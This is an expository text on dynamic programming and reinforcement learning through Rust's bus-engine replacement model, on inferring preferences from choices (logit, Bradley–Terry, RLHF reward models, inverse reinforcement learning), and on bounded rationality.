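The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) calls this a renewal problem because replacement resets the state. In the equation above, the second option, replacing the engine, is equally good whatever the old engine's mileage. If running costs rise with mileage, keeping the engine becomes less attractive as mileage grows, so there is a single mileage above which the manager should always replace it.

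Zurcher replaced some engines at about 82,000 miles and others at 387,000, so no single mileage threshold fits his decisions. In a Markov decision process, the state is assumed to contain everything that affects the odds and the rewards, and mileage alone evidently did not. Rust therefore added to the state some things that Zurcher could see but an economist could not, such as a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly or a shortage of free service bays.

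### A garage with three levels of wear

A smaller version can be solved by hand. An engine has wear level 0, 1 or 2, and running it for one period costs 0, 2 or 5. Wear rises by one level each period until it reaches 2. A replacement costs 4, and the bus then runs as new for that period, so it starts the next one at level 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The Bellman equation becomes three equations:

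V(0) = min { 0 + 0.9 V(1), 4 + 0.9 V(1) }

V(1) = min { 2 + 0.9 V(2), 4 + 0.9 V(1) }

V(2) = min { 5 + 0.9 V(2), 4 + 0.9 V(1) }

Suppose the best rule is to replace only at level 2. Then V(1) = 2 + 0.9 V(2) and V(2) = 4 + 0.9 V(1). Substituting one into the other gives V(1) = 5.6 / 0.19, or about 29.5, and so V(2) is about 30.5 and V(0) about 26.5. To check the guess, work out the long-run cost of each action at each level, assuming that the manager follows this rule afterwards:

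| Wear | Keep now | Replace now | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 30.5 | Keep |
| 1 | 29.5 | 30.5 | Keep |
| 2 | 32.5 | 30.5 | Replace |

The rule chooses the better action at every level, so these numbers satisfy the Bellman equation. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one solution, so no other rule can do better, even one that uses the bus's whole history.

A manager who looked only at the current period would find the same rule, because replacing costs 4 and running a worn engine costs 5. If the replacement price rose to 6, that manager would stop replacing engines, but replacing at level 2 would still be best. It stays best up to a price of 7.7 because a new engine also saves money in later periods.

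### Finding the rule from a known model

A problem with three levels of wear is small enough to solve by guessing a rule and checking it. For larger problems, dynamic programming finds the rule systematically if the costs and transition probabilities are known.

One method, value iteration, starts with any values for V, puts them into the right-hand side of the equation, and takes the results as the new V. Starting from zero, the first three rounds for the small garage give these costs for levels 0, 1 and 2:

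- Round 1: 0, 2, 4
- Round 2: 1.8, 5.6, 5.8
- Round 3: 5.0, 7.2, 9.0

Each round adds one period to the plan, so round 3 gives the lowest cost of running the garage for three periods and then closing it. Each round also multiplies the largest error by 0.9. After 44 rounds the error is about a hundredth of its starting size, and the values are 26.2, 29.2 and 30.2.

Policy iteration instead starts with a rule, calculates the exact long-run cost of following it for ever, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats. Suppose the garage starts by never replacing anything, which costs 42.3, 47 and 50 from the three levels. Given those costs, replacing looks better at levels 1 and 2. The new rule costs 36, 40 and 40. Keeping now looks better at level 1, so the method reverses that part of the change and replaces only at level 2. No further change helps, so it stops after two changes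 of rule.

The difference grows as the future matters more. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calculates that value iteration needs 459 rounds to cut the error a hundredfold at a discount factor of 0.99, whereas policy iteration typically finishes in five to ten. At the monthly factor of 0.9999 that Rust used for his main estimates, value iteration would need about 46,000 rounds. Policy iteration is a form of Newton's method for solving equations. Rust used a method from the same family, which solved for 90 unknowns in two iterations and took about a minute on an IBM PC.

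### Finding the rule from experience

Reinforcement learning can do without the table of costs and probabilities. The learner only needs to act, pay whatever the action costs, and see what state comes next. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. This is the long-run cost of taking that action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each step it updates one estimate:

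Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [cost + γ min Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose every estimate in the small garage starts at 0 and α is 0.5.

1. At level 2 the learner keeps the engine, pays 5 and stays at level 2. Q(2, keep) moves halfway from 0 to 5, to 2.5.
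2. It then replaces the engine, pays 4 and moves to level 1. Q(2, replace) rises to 2.
3. At level 1 it keeps the engine, pays 2 and returns to level 2, where the cheapest estimate is now 2. The new evidence is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, so Q(1, keep) rises to 1.9.

In the third step, what the learner found out about level 2 starts to affect its estimate for level 1. With enough steps, the estimates approach the figures in the table above. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that this happens with probability one in any finite problem with bounded rewards, if two conditions hold. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink slowly enough for learning to continue but fast enough for random errors to average out.

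The requirement to try everything means that past records may not be enough. If a garage has always replaced its engines at level 1, its records contain nothing about level 2, and more records of the same kind would not show whether waiting would have been cheaper. To find out, the garage has to let a few engines run to level 2.

Random outcomes make learning slow. Nothing is random in the small garage, so a learner that recorded its results would know every cost and every next state after six trials, and could then plan exactly. In Rawat's two-state example, an engine that is kept wears out with probability one half each period. Policy iteration solved this problem in two steps. Q-learning took 40,000 sweeps through all the states and actions to reduce its average error from 4.81 to 0.03, which value iteration would do in about 48 sweeps. Not keeping records also slows learning. In the worst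 case, basic Q-learning needs about 1/(1−γ) times as many samples as a learner that first estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with them. At a discount factor of 0.9, that is about 10 times as many.

Learning pays off when the problem is too big for exact methods, or when running a simulator is easier than writing down the probabilities. Rawat tested this on a fleet of buses with six mileage bands each and a limit on how many engines the garage could replace at once. Because of the limit, the manager has to consider all the buses together, and every extra bus multiplies the number of states by six. A deep Q-network, which estimates Q with a neural network instead of a table, competed with value iteration and with a simple rule of replacing engines above a fixed mileage. The figures are long-run costs:

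| Buses | States | Time for value iteration | Value iteration | Deep Q-network | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 0.5 seconds | 165.1 | 165.1 | 167.7 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 6.6 seconds | 220.4 | 220.4 | 223.8 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 78 seconds | 276.7 | 276.9 | 281.1 |
| 6 | 46,656 | Not run | – | 334.7 | 336.7 |

The network almost matches the exact answer wherever one is available. No exact answer is available for six buses, so it is unknown how close the network came, and its lead over the simple rule is only about one standard error. Six buses are not really beyond exact methods, since Rawat wrote the value iteration in slow, plain Python and estimates that better code would run ten to a hundred times faster. But the number of states grows so quickly with each added bus that faster code would let exact methods handle only one or two more.

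The proof that Q-learning converges also no longer applies when a network replaces the table. In 1995 Leemon Baird constructed a problem with only six states in which Q-learning's estimates grow without limit. This can happen when a learner approximates its values instead of storing them separately, updates estimates from other estimates, and learns about one policy while following another. Deep Q-networks do all three, yet they often work. Rawat warns that such methods can settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem, and finds that exact dynamic programming generally does as well or better where it is feasible.

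### Translating the terms

The two fields have different names for most of these quantities. The main equivalents in Rawat's survey are:

| Machine learning | Economics | In the small garage |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Utility or payoff in one period | Minus the period's cost |
| Return | Present value | All future rewards, discounted and added up |
| Policy | Decision rule | Replace at level 2 |
| Action value (Q) | Choice-specific value | −32.5 for keeping at level 2 |
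| Transition probabilities | Law of motion | Wear rises one level a period |

Economics and reinforcement learning use some of the same words to mean different things. To an economist, a policy is usually something a government sets, such as a tax, and evaluating it means asking how people will respond. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and evaluating it means calculating its expected return. An economist's model is a set of claims about people's preferences and circumstances that data could contradict, while a reinforcement-learning researcher's model is usually the transition probabilities and rewards.

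The discount factor has the same name and the same place in the equation in both fields. Economists regard it as a fact about how patient someone is, while reinforcement learning researchers often choose it as a setting. Rawat's fleet experiment used 0.95 instead of Rust's 0.9999, because the higher figure produced such large values that the network's training became unstable. The lower figure is sensible for comparing algorithms, but in a study of Zurcher it would mean assuming that he cared much less about next year's repair bills.

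### Inference and control

Rawat traces these differences to two cultures, which largely match the economist's aim of describing choices and the AI researcher's aim of building a system that makes them. In the culture of inference, researchers estimate the objective and the transition probabilities from observed behaviour, and the best policy follows from those estimates. In the culture of control, engineers and reinforcement-learning researchers usually take the objective as given and try to find and run a good policy with the computing power they have.

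Rust made the same distinction in a footnote in 1987. Operations researchers had long worked out the best replacement strategy from assumed costs. Rust was solving the "inverse" problem of inferring, from Zurcher's replacements, the costs that would make them optimal.

For one group of buses, Rust estimated the cost of a replacement at 10.075 in the units of his utility function, with a standard error of 1.58, so the records are compatible with anything from about 7 to 13. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) uses the same buses to test learning algorithms, and sets the cost at Rust's estimate, rounded to 10.08. The paper leaves out the factors that only Zurcher could see, and states that its optimal policy is not a model of his decisions. The uncertainty in Rust's estimate doesn't matter for this test, because the algorithms need a definite problem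 to solve, whether or not it is exactly Zurcher's.

Even a formula for making random choices has two readings. In a common method, the probability of replacing an engine is

e^(−Q(replace)/τ) / [e^(−Q(keep)/τ) + e^(−Q(replace)/τ)]

where a larger τ makes the choice more random. With τ = 1 and the costs in the earlier table, the garage would replace about 88% of engines at level 2 and 26% at level 1. For a reinforcement learner this is a way to explore: it sometimes takes the action that looks worse, in case its estimates are wrong. Rust's model contains a formula of the same form, though there Q also allows for future events that the economist cannot see. His Zurcher never chooses at random. He knows which bays are free and which buses are running badly, and the economist, who doesn't, can only give odds. As Rawat puts it, the learner randomises because it is ignorant of its environment,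 while the economic agent only appears to, because the observer is ignorant of the agent's preferences.

Economists and machine learning researchers also borrow from each other. Rust's method must solve the Bellman equation again for every set of costs it tries, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (2026) therefore uses reinforcement learning for inference, and tests this approach on a replacement problem with five states, small enough for the older method to solve too.

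Taking the objective as given is risky when part of it is hard to measure. Suppose a worn engine in the small garage costs 5 units to run, and 2 of those are lost goodwill from stranded passengers, which appears on no invoice. A program that used only the invoices would set the running cost at level 2 to 3 units. On those figures, the best policy would be never to replace an engine, because the long-run cost of keeping a worn one would be 30, against 30.1 for replacing it. The program would have solved its equation correctly, but the garage's true long-run cost, starting from a new engine, would be 42.3 instead of 26.5. Rust had no figures for breakdowns or goodwill either, and tried to infer the total cost from Zurcher's decisions.

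## Inferring goals from choices

Rust's attempt to infer Zurcher's costs from his decisions is one case of the general problem of working out what someone wants from what they choose. Economists have studied this problem since the 1930s. AI developers now face it too, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer.

### Revealed preference

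In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on what people buy, without assumptions about what they feel. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves of bread $2, and a shopper spends $7 on one apple and three loaves. Three apples and one loaf would have cost only $5, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the basket with more bread. A week later apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and the shopper spends $7 on three apples and one loaf, although the earlier basket would now cost $5. If the shopper's tastes haven't changed and more food is better than less, no utility function fits both purchases.

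According to Rawat, Hendrik Houthakker extended this idea to longer chains of purchases in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat proved exactly which finite records of purchases a utility function can fit. It can fit those with no loop of baskets in which the shopper, when buying each basket, could have afforded the next one instead, at least once with money to spare. The two purchases above form such a loop.

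One inconsistent purchase in a thousand can rule out every utility function under Afriat's test, and people do choose differently on different days. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had already suggested a way to handle such variation. In a random utility model, each option's utility is a fixed amount plus a random amount that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option with the highest total. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived a simple formula for choice probabilities from an axiom about odds. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula from random utilities and used it to estimate preferences.

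### The logit formula

Let option i have utility uᵢ and noise εᵢ. In McFadden's model, the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The choice probabilities then follow in three steps.

1. Suppose option i's noise happens to be ε. Option i beats option j if j's noise is below uᵢ − uⱼ + ε, which has probability exp(−e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ + ε))).
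2. Since the noise terms are independent, the chance of beating every rival is the product of these probabilities. It still has to be averaged over all the values ε could take. Writing t for e^(−ε) turns that average into the integral of e^(−Kt) from zero to infinity, where K = Σ e^(uⱼ − uᵢ) and the sum includes i itself.
3. The integral equals 1/K. Multiplying top and bottom by e^(uᵢ) gives

P(i) = e^(uᵢ) / Σ e^(uⱼ)

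This is the multinomial logit formula. With only two options it becomes

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

If A's utility is 1.1 higher than B's, the person chooses A about 75% of the time, or three times as often as B. Each further 1.1 triples the odds, so a gap of 2.2 means odds of nine to one, or 90%. An economist uses the formula in reverse to infer the utility gap from the choices. Someone who picks A 75% of the time has a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. Statisticians call the two-option version the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952.

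These utilities are measured relative to the amount of noise in the choices. A gap of 1.1 may reflect a strong preference in an erratic chooser or a weak one in a consistent chooser, and it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

### Preference training as choice estimation

To train a language model on people's preferences, developers show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives each answer a score r. The predicted probability that the person prefers answer 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores in place of utilities. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average loss, −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. If the preferred answer scores 1.1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.29,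 and if it scores 1.1 lower, the loss is 1.39.

Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but fits the same formula to the same comparisons.

As Rawat points out, this is the binary logit that economists use to estimate, for example, how commuters weigh time against money. Its assumptions are therefore about preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two scores affects the odds, and it doesn't matter who is judging. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of transitivity and the reliance on score differences.

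The formula is also stricter than Afriat's test. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the gaps between the scores add up to 2.2, and the formula puts the rate for A over C at 90%. A rate of 80% would still be transitive, but no set of scores could reproduce all three figures.

Comparisons also do not determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so the scores cannot be used to tell whether the better of two answers was good. A rater who picks the less dangerous of two dangerous answers supplies the same kind of data as one who picks the better of two excellent answers.

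A fitted score can be meaningful even if the choices don't come from a utility function. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that when preferred and rejected answers vary independently of each other, the score is the logarithm of how many times as common an answer is among preferred answers as among rejected ones. An answer three times as common among preferred answers scores 1.1. The score describes the comparison data accurately, but whether it measures how much anyone values the answer depends on the four assumptions.

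### Inferring rewards from behaviour over time

A record of behaviour over time is harder to interpret, because people take many actions for their later effects. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this problem to machine learning in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring from an expert's behaviour the reward that the expert was maximising. Economists call Rust's version of the problem dynamic discrete choice.

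In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two traditions. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past data gave little evidence about the effects of a lower one. A team that included Rust estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax and then simulated the effects of other tax rates. Engineers mostly want a reward they can use to train a machine. Google researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24% on the researchers' measure of quality.

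The mathematics is nearly the same. Rust's model adds Gumbel noise to the reward of each action. The most common kind of inverse reinforcement learning instead gives the agent a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two models predict identical behaviour if the noise has an average of zero and a standard scale and the bonus has a weight of one. Both replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoother function:

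V(s) = ln Σ e^(Q(s, a))

No record of states and actions can therefore show whether a person had reasons that nobody wrote down or simply liked variety.

### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Take a worker who lives in a village or a city and decides each year whether to stay or move. The worker moves to the city and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, both columns of rewards explain this behaviour:

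| Action | Enjoys the city | Enjoys arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the village | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the city | −2 | 7 |
| Stay in the city | 1 | 0 |
| Move back to the village | −1 | −11 |

In the left column, a year in the city is worth 1 and any move is worth −2. In the right column, the worker gets nothing from living in either place, but loves arriving in the city and hates leaving it.

Anyone can produce such alternatives. Choose a number Φ(s) for each state and replace every reward with

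r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (the expected Φ of the next state)

Here Φ is −10 for the city and 0 for the village. The formula subtracts an amount for next year's state and adds it back a year later, so every plan from the same starting point gains or loses the same total, and the ranking of plans does not change. Kang shows that this also holds for noisy choosers, and that the formula accounts for all the ambiguity if the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known. The worker has four unknown rewards, but the record contains only two independent facts, which are how often the worker moves from each place.

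The ambiguity does no harm until circumstances change. Suppose the city starts issuing one-year permits, after which workers must return to the village free of charge. A worker who enjoys the city would now give up 2 to gain a single year worth 0.9 after discounting, and so stays in the village. A worker who enjoys arriving gains 7 every other year and keeps moving. An economist who had picked the wrong column would mispredict the effect of the reform, even though that column fitted past choices perfectly.

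In the extreme case, an observer can set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward function always fits the person's choices perfectly. It is similar to Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, and equally uninformative.

The usual remedy is to fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state in advance. Setting the reward for staying to 0 in the village and 1 in the city gives the left column, while changing the city's reward to 0 gives the right column. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) generalises this method by fixing the average reward in each state.

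Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that rules out no preferences, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". They have different uses in mind. An arbitrary anchor is enough to find some reward that fits the behaviour, as *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) notes, but the anchor has to be true to predict the effect of the permits.

Evidence from a second environment is better than an assumption. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone's choices under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities identifies the reward up to a constant. In the example, choices from the first year of the permit scheme would settle the question.

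Engineers have also tried to learn which part of a reward will carry over to new conditions. In a 2018 experiment, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A system trained to match an expert's behaviour failed completely, while one that had learned a portable reward found a new way to crawl. The guarantee that such a reward will carry over requires, among other things, that it depends only on the state and that nothing in the environment is random. The worker's rewards would fail the first of these conditions, because moving has a cost.

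### A language model's scores as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, apply McFadden's model to the language model itself. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws the next token with probability

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(uⱼ/τ)

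where uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is a setting called temperature. Buchanan and Foster's proposition is that this rule is exactly a random utility model in which the scores are the utilities and the Gumbel noise has scale τ. Their proof is the three-step derivation above, with every utility gap divided by τ. At a temperature of 1, a token that scores 1.1 more than its only serious rival wins 75% of the time. At 0.5 it wins 90% of the time, and at 2 only 63%. As τ approaches zero, the highest score always wins.

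The result is useful for measurement. An economist has to estimate a person's utilities from many choices and an assumption about the noise in them. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can ask the model to choose between options A and B and read the gap between their scores directly, without sampling any answers. The model's choices are also actually random, unlike those of Rust's Zurcher, and the user sets how random they are.

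Any list of positive probabilities fits the formula, because one can always set uᵢ = τ ln P(i), so the proposition doesn't show that language models have preferences in any richer sense. A program that typed letters at their frequencies in English would also have "utilities", and the letter e would have the highest. If a language model gives "Paris" a high score after the words "The capital of France is", the score reflects what the model has learned about text and geography and doesn't imply that the model wants Paris.

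The scores reveal a preference between two investments only if they follow the investments when the labels A and B are swapped, and stay the same when irrelevant parts of the prompt change. Buchanan and Foster treat these as conditions to test, "not mechanical consequences of the architecture". In their tests, models ranked investments fairly consistently but often favoured an option for its position. They also limit their claims to portfolio choices that a model makes with one token, before any reasoning. When a model reasons at length before acting, the formula describes each token it writes, but the proposition doesn't imply that the final decision follows the same utilities.

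### Similar options

The logit formula implies that the odds between two options depend only on those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and their standard counterexample concerns buses. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Under the formula, the odds between the car and the blue bus stay at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option has a probability of one third. In reality, the commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the rest between the buses.

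The formula goes wrong because it gives every option its own independent noise. On a day when the commuter doesn't want to take a bus, they won't want a red one or a blue one.

Comparisons between pairs have the same problem. Suppose one answer is a copy of another with a spelling mistake added. Raters choose the original over the copy 95% of the time, because the two differ in nothing else. Against a third answer in a very different style, the original wins 52% of the time and the copy 48%. From those two figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the original should beat the copy only 54% of the time. A single score per answer cannot capture both how good the answers are and how easy they are to compare.

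Economists usually fix this by letting similar options share some of their noise, for example by grouping the buses together. This takes more computing time. Rawat and Rust note that most alternatives to independent Gumbel noise, including the normal distribution, give no simple formula for the probabilities.

In a language model, the independence property holds exactly among the tokens available at one step. But offering a third option means changing the prompt, which can change every score, so experimenters have to test whether the odds between the original two options stay the same. They also have to account for different tokens that represent the same option. Many models have several tokens for the letter A, with and without a leading space, and Buchanan and Foster add up those tokens' probabilities before comparing A with B.

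### Raters who disagree

A reward model usually pools the judgments of many people. Suppose a user asks about a medicine. Answer A gives exact doses, and answer B advises asking a pharmacist. Sixty per cent of raters prefer A by 3 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 10 units because they worry about overdoses. The first group chooses A 95% of the time and the second almost never, so A wins 57% of comparisons and the fitted reward puts it ahead by 0.29. Yet the raters' average utility is 2.2 units higher for B. (That average treats a unit of noise as worth the same to everyone, which is an assumption in itself.)

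When preferences depend on something the learner doesn't observe, such as who is judging, and developers draw the pairs uniformly at random, the fitted reward model ranks options by their average chance of winning, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The ranking reflects how often an option wins, but not how much the choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this general result, and *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites it.

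The Borda count has well-known weaknesses, including that its ranking depends on which answers developers include and on whether raters report honestly. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins 80% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so A comes first. If the two raters in the minority pretend to like A least, A's average falls to 60% and B comes first, although a majority still prefers A to B. The false reports change the winner only because C, which all five raters like least, is among the answers.

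Rawat describes pooled reward learning as a hidden rule for combining people's preferences, and the proposed remedies make the rule explicit. Developers can fit separate rewards for different people or groups. A method called MaxMin-RLHF trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst, which requires putting the groups' rewards on a common scale. Nash learning drops the single score and looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. It can therefore handle circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

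In the five-rater example, Nash learning picks A whether or not the minority is honest. But it would also pick the answer with exact doses, because it counts wins, not how strongly people prefer each answer. Rawat reports a proof that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to people who disagree causes an unavoidable loss of welfare, and that Nash learning achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. Even with that guarantee, results can be bad in particular cases, and someone still has to decide whether a large harm to a minority should outweigh a small benefit to the majority.

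### Choices that are mistakes

Choices are imperfect evidence of what people want because some of them are errors. Random errors do limited damage. If raters would choose the better answer 95% of the time but click at random on a tenth of comparisons, they end up choosing it 90.5% of the time. The estimated gap between the answers shrinks from 2.9 to 2.3, but their order doesn't change. Systematic errors are worse. If most raters overlook a bug in a well-presented program, the reward model learns to score the faulty program higher, and adding more raters who make the same mistake makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

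An early Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning treated unexplained variation in behaviour as error rather than as the result of hidden circumstances or a taste for variety. Rawat and Rust point out that the success of chess programs challenges the assumption that people choose rationally, because if a program beats every human, humans evidently don't play optimally. An observer who assumed optimal play would have to infer that a beginner who loses a queen wanted to lose it.

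Beliefs also make it hard to infer goals from choices. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain or may like umbrellas. Economists can separate beliefs from goals when they know one of them. In a study of professional tennis, economists could safely assume that servers wanted to win the game. They used this to infer what the servers believed about where to aim, and concluded that mistaken beliefs explained the servers' poor choices. Nobody knows as exactly what people want when they rate chatbot answers.

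Some developers use a language model as the judge instead, which saves money but doesn't guarantee a consistent set of preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model's answers value one flight at $300 and another at $350, and both cost $200, then when asked to compare them it should answer that the second could cost $50 more before the person became indifferent. The models' answers to the two kinds of question disagreed by large amounts, even when the researchers averaged over repeated answers, so no single utility function could reproduce them. The test measures only consistency, so a model could pass it and still misjudge the person.

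A more direct approach is to include the causes of error in the model of the chooser. Cognitive scientists have built models that infer a person's goals and false beliefs together. In 2020 William Hoiles and colleagues applied the theory of rational inattention to people commenting on YouTube videos. The theory assumes that attention takes effort and that people attend only as much as is worthwhile. The method estimates both this effort and people's preferences from the same choices. Rawat and Rust report that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who don't optimise perfectly.

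## Deciding with limited computation

People and machines often fail to choose the best action because finding it takes too much computation. A chess program could in principle follow every line of play to the end of the game and then make the best move. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so the program would run out of time and lose.

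The bus garage was an easy case because efficient algorithms exist for Markov decision processes with known odds. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) notes that no efficient algorithm finds the exact best policy when the odds are unknown or the agent sees only part of the state. Most real tasks have at least one of these problems.

### Good enough

Herbert Simon suggested that real decision-makers satisfice, meaning that they set a target, or aspiration level, and search until they find an option that meets it. Suppose a tenant views flats in random order, and their quality scores are evenly spread between 0 and 100. With an aspiration level of 90, the tenant needs ten viewings on average and ends up with a flat that scores about 95. With a level of 99, the search takes about 100 viewings and the flat scores about 99.5. If we subtract 0.1 points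 for each viewing, the lower aspiration level gives the better result, about 94 compared with 89.5.

The best level here is about 95.5. But finding it is another optimisation problem, and the tenant has to know how quality varies among flats to solve it. Russell and Subramanian think that satisficing is useful for describing real decision-makers, but that Simon's work gave no general method for designing one. A designer could sometimes calculate the best level, but the theory did not compare different ways of searching.

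### The value of computation

In 1971 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed a standard he called type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility after taking into account the time and effort of deliberation. Thinking then becomes an action like any other, and is worth doing if it improves the decision enough to justify that time and effort.

Suppose a chess program rates move A at 0.60 and move B at 0.55, where 1 is a certain win. One more second of search has a one-in-five chance of revealing that B wins outright; otherwise, the program will still play A. The extra second therefore adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.08 to expected utility. If no possible search result would change the move, the extra second would add nothing, however much the program learned.

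Suppose also that each second costs 0.05, because the program will need the time later in the game, and that a second extra second would add only 0.03:

| Extra seconds | Total gain | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The program should stop after one second. But a program that considers only the next second of computation can stop too early. A third second might add 0.10, for example, if the search then became deep enough to reveal the benefit of a sacrifice. Three seconds would then have a net gain of 0.06, and the program should keep going.

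The program also needs a way to obtain the figures 0.08 and 0.03. Estimating the value of a second of search takes time, so the program should first consider whether the estimate is worth making. That takes time too, and so on. Real chess programs avoid this infinite regress by limiting their search with a rule that takes little computation. Such a rule can work well, but it doesn't meet Good's standard, at least as Russell and Subramanian interpret it, because the standard requires the best possible deliberation for each decision. They add that choosing the best deliberation is often harder than the original problem.

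### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to judge whole programs instead of single decisions. A machine M can run only a limited set of programs, L_M. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility that results from running program l on machine M in the environments E. The bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

In words, it is the program with the highest expected utility among those the machine can run. This ends the regress because a program's expected utility already reflects all the time it spends thinking, and is lower if the program spends too long deciding how long to think.

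Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always attainable. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian admit that nobody knows which. The definition moves the hard computation from the agent to its designer, who may have much more time.

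They did find the best program in simpler cases. Suppose a machine has three procedures for making a decision, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If each second of delay reduces an answer's value by a fixed amount, the machine should run the procedure whose answer is worth the most after that reduction. But if a deadline will arrive at a random moment in the next ten seconds, the seven-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure finishes half the time and is worth 0.25, so it is the better choice even though its answers are worse.

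Their main result is that a single program can do nearly as well at any deadline as a program specialized for that deadline. This universal program runs the best program for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose a specialized program needs *t* units. The first deadline in the series that is long enough is shorter than 2*t*, and all the runs up to and including it take less than 4*t* in total. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program therefore has an equally good answer within *t* units.

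A factor of four is small, given that the deadline doesn't have to be known in advance. But the construction requires already having a good program for each fixed deadline. The universal program also needs either a signal that the deadline has arrived or, if the loss from delay is known, a target for the quality of the answer, which is equivalent to Simon's aspiration level.

### A price for leaving the default

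Another approach avoids modelling the machine and puts a price on how far a decision moves from a default. Let q(a) be the probability of action a before any deliberation, and p(a) its probability afterwards. As Gottwald and Braun (2018) set it out in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, the agent maximises

Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. The solution is

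p*(a) = q(a) e^(βU(a)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange the solution to get U(a) = (1/β) [ln (p*(a)/q(a)) + ln Z], and put this into the objective. It becomes

(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/p*(a)]

The first term does not depend on p. The second is a divergence from p*, so the agent loses something unless p equals p*.

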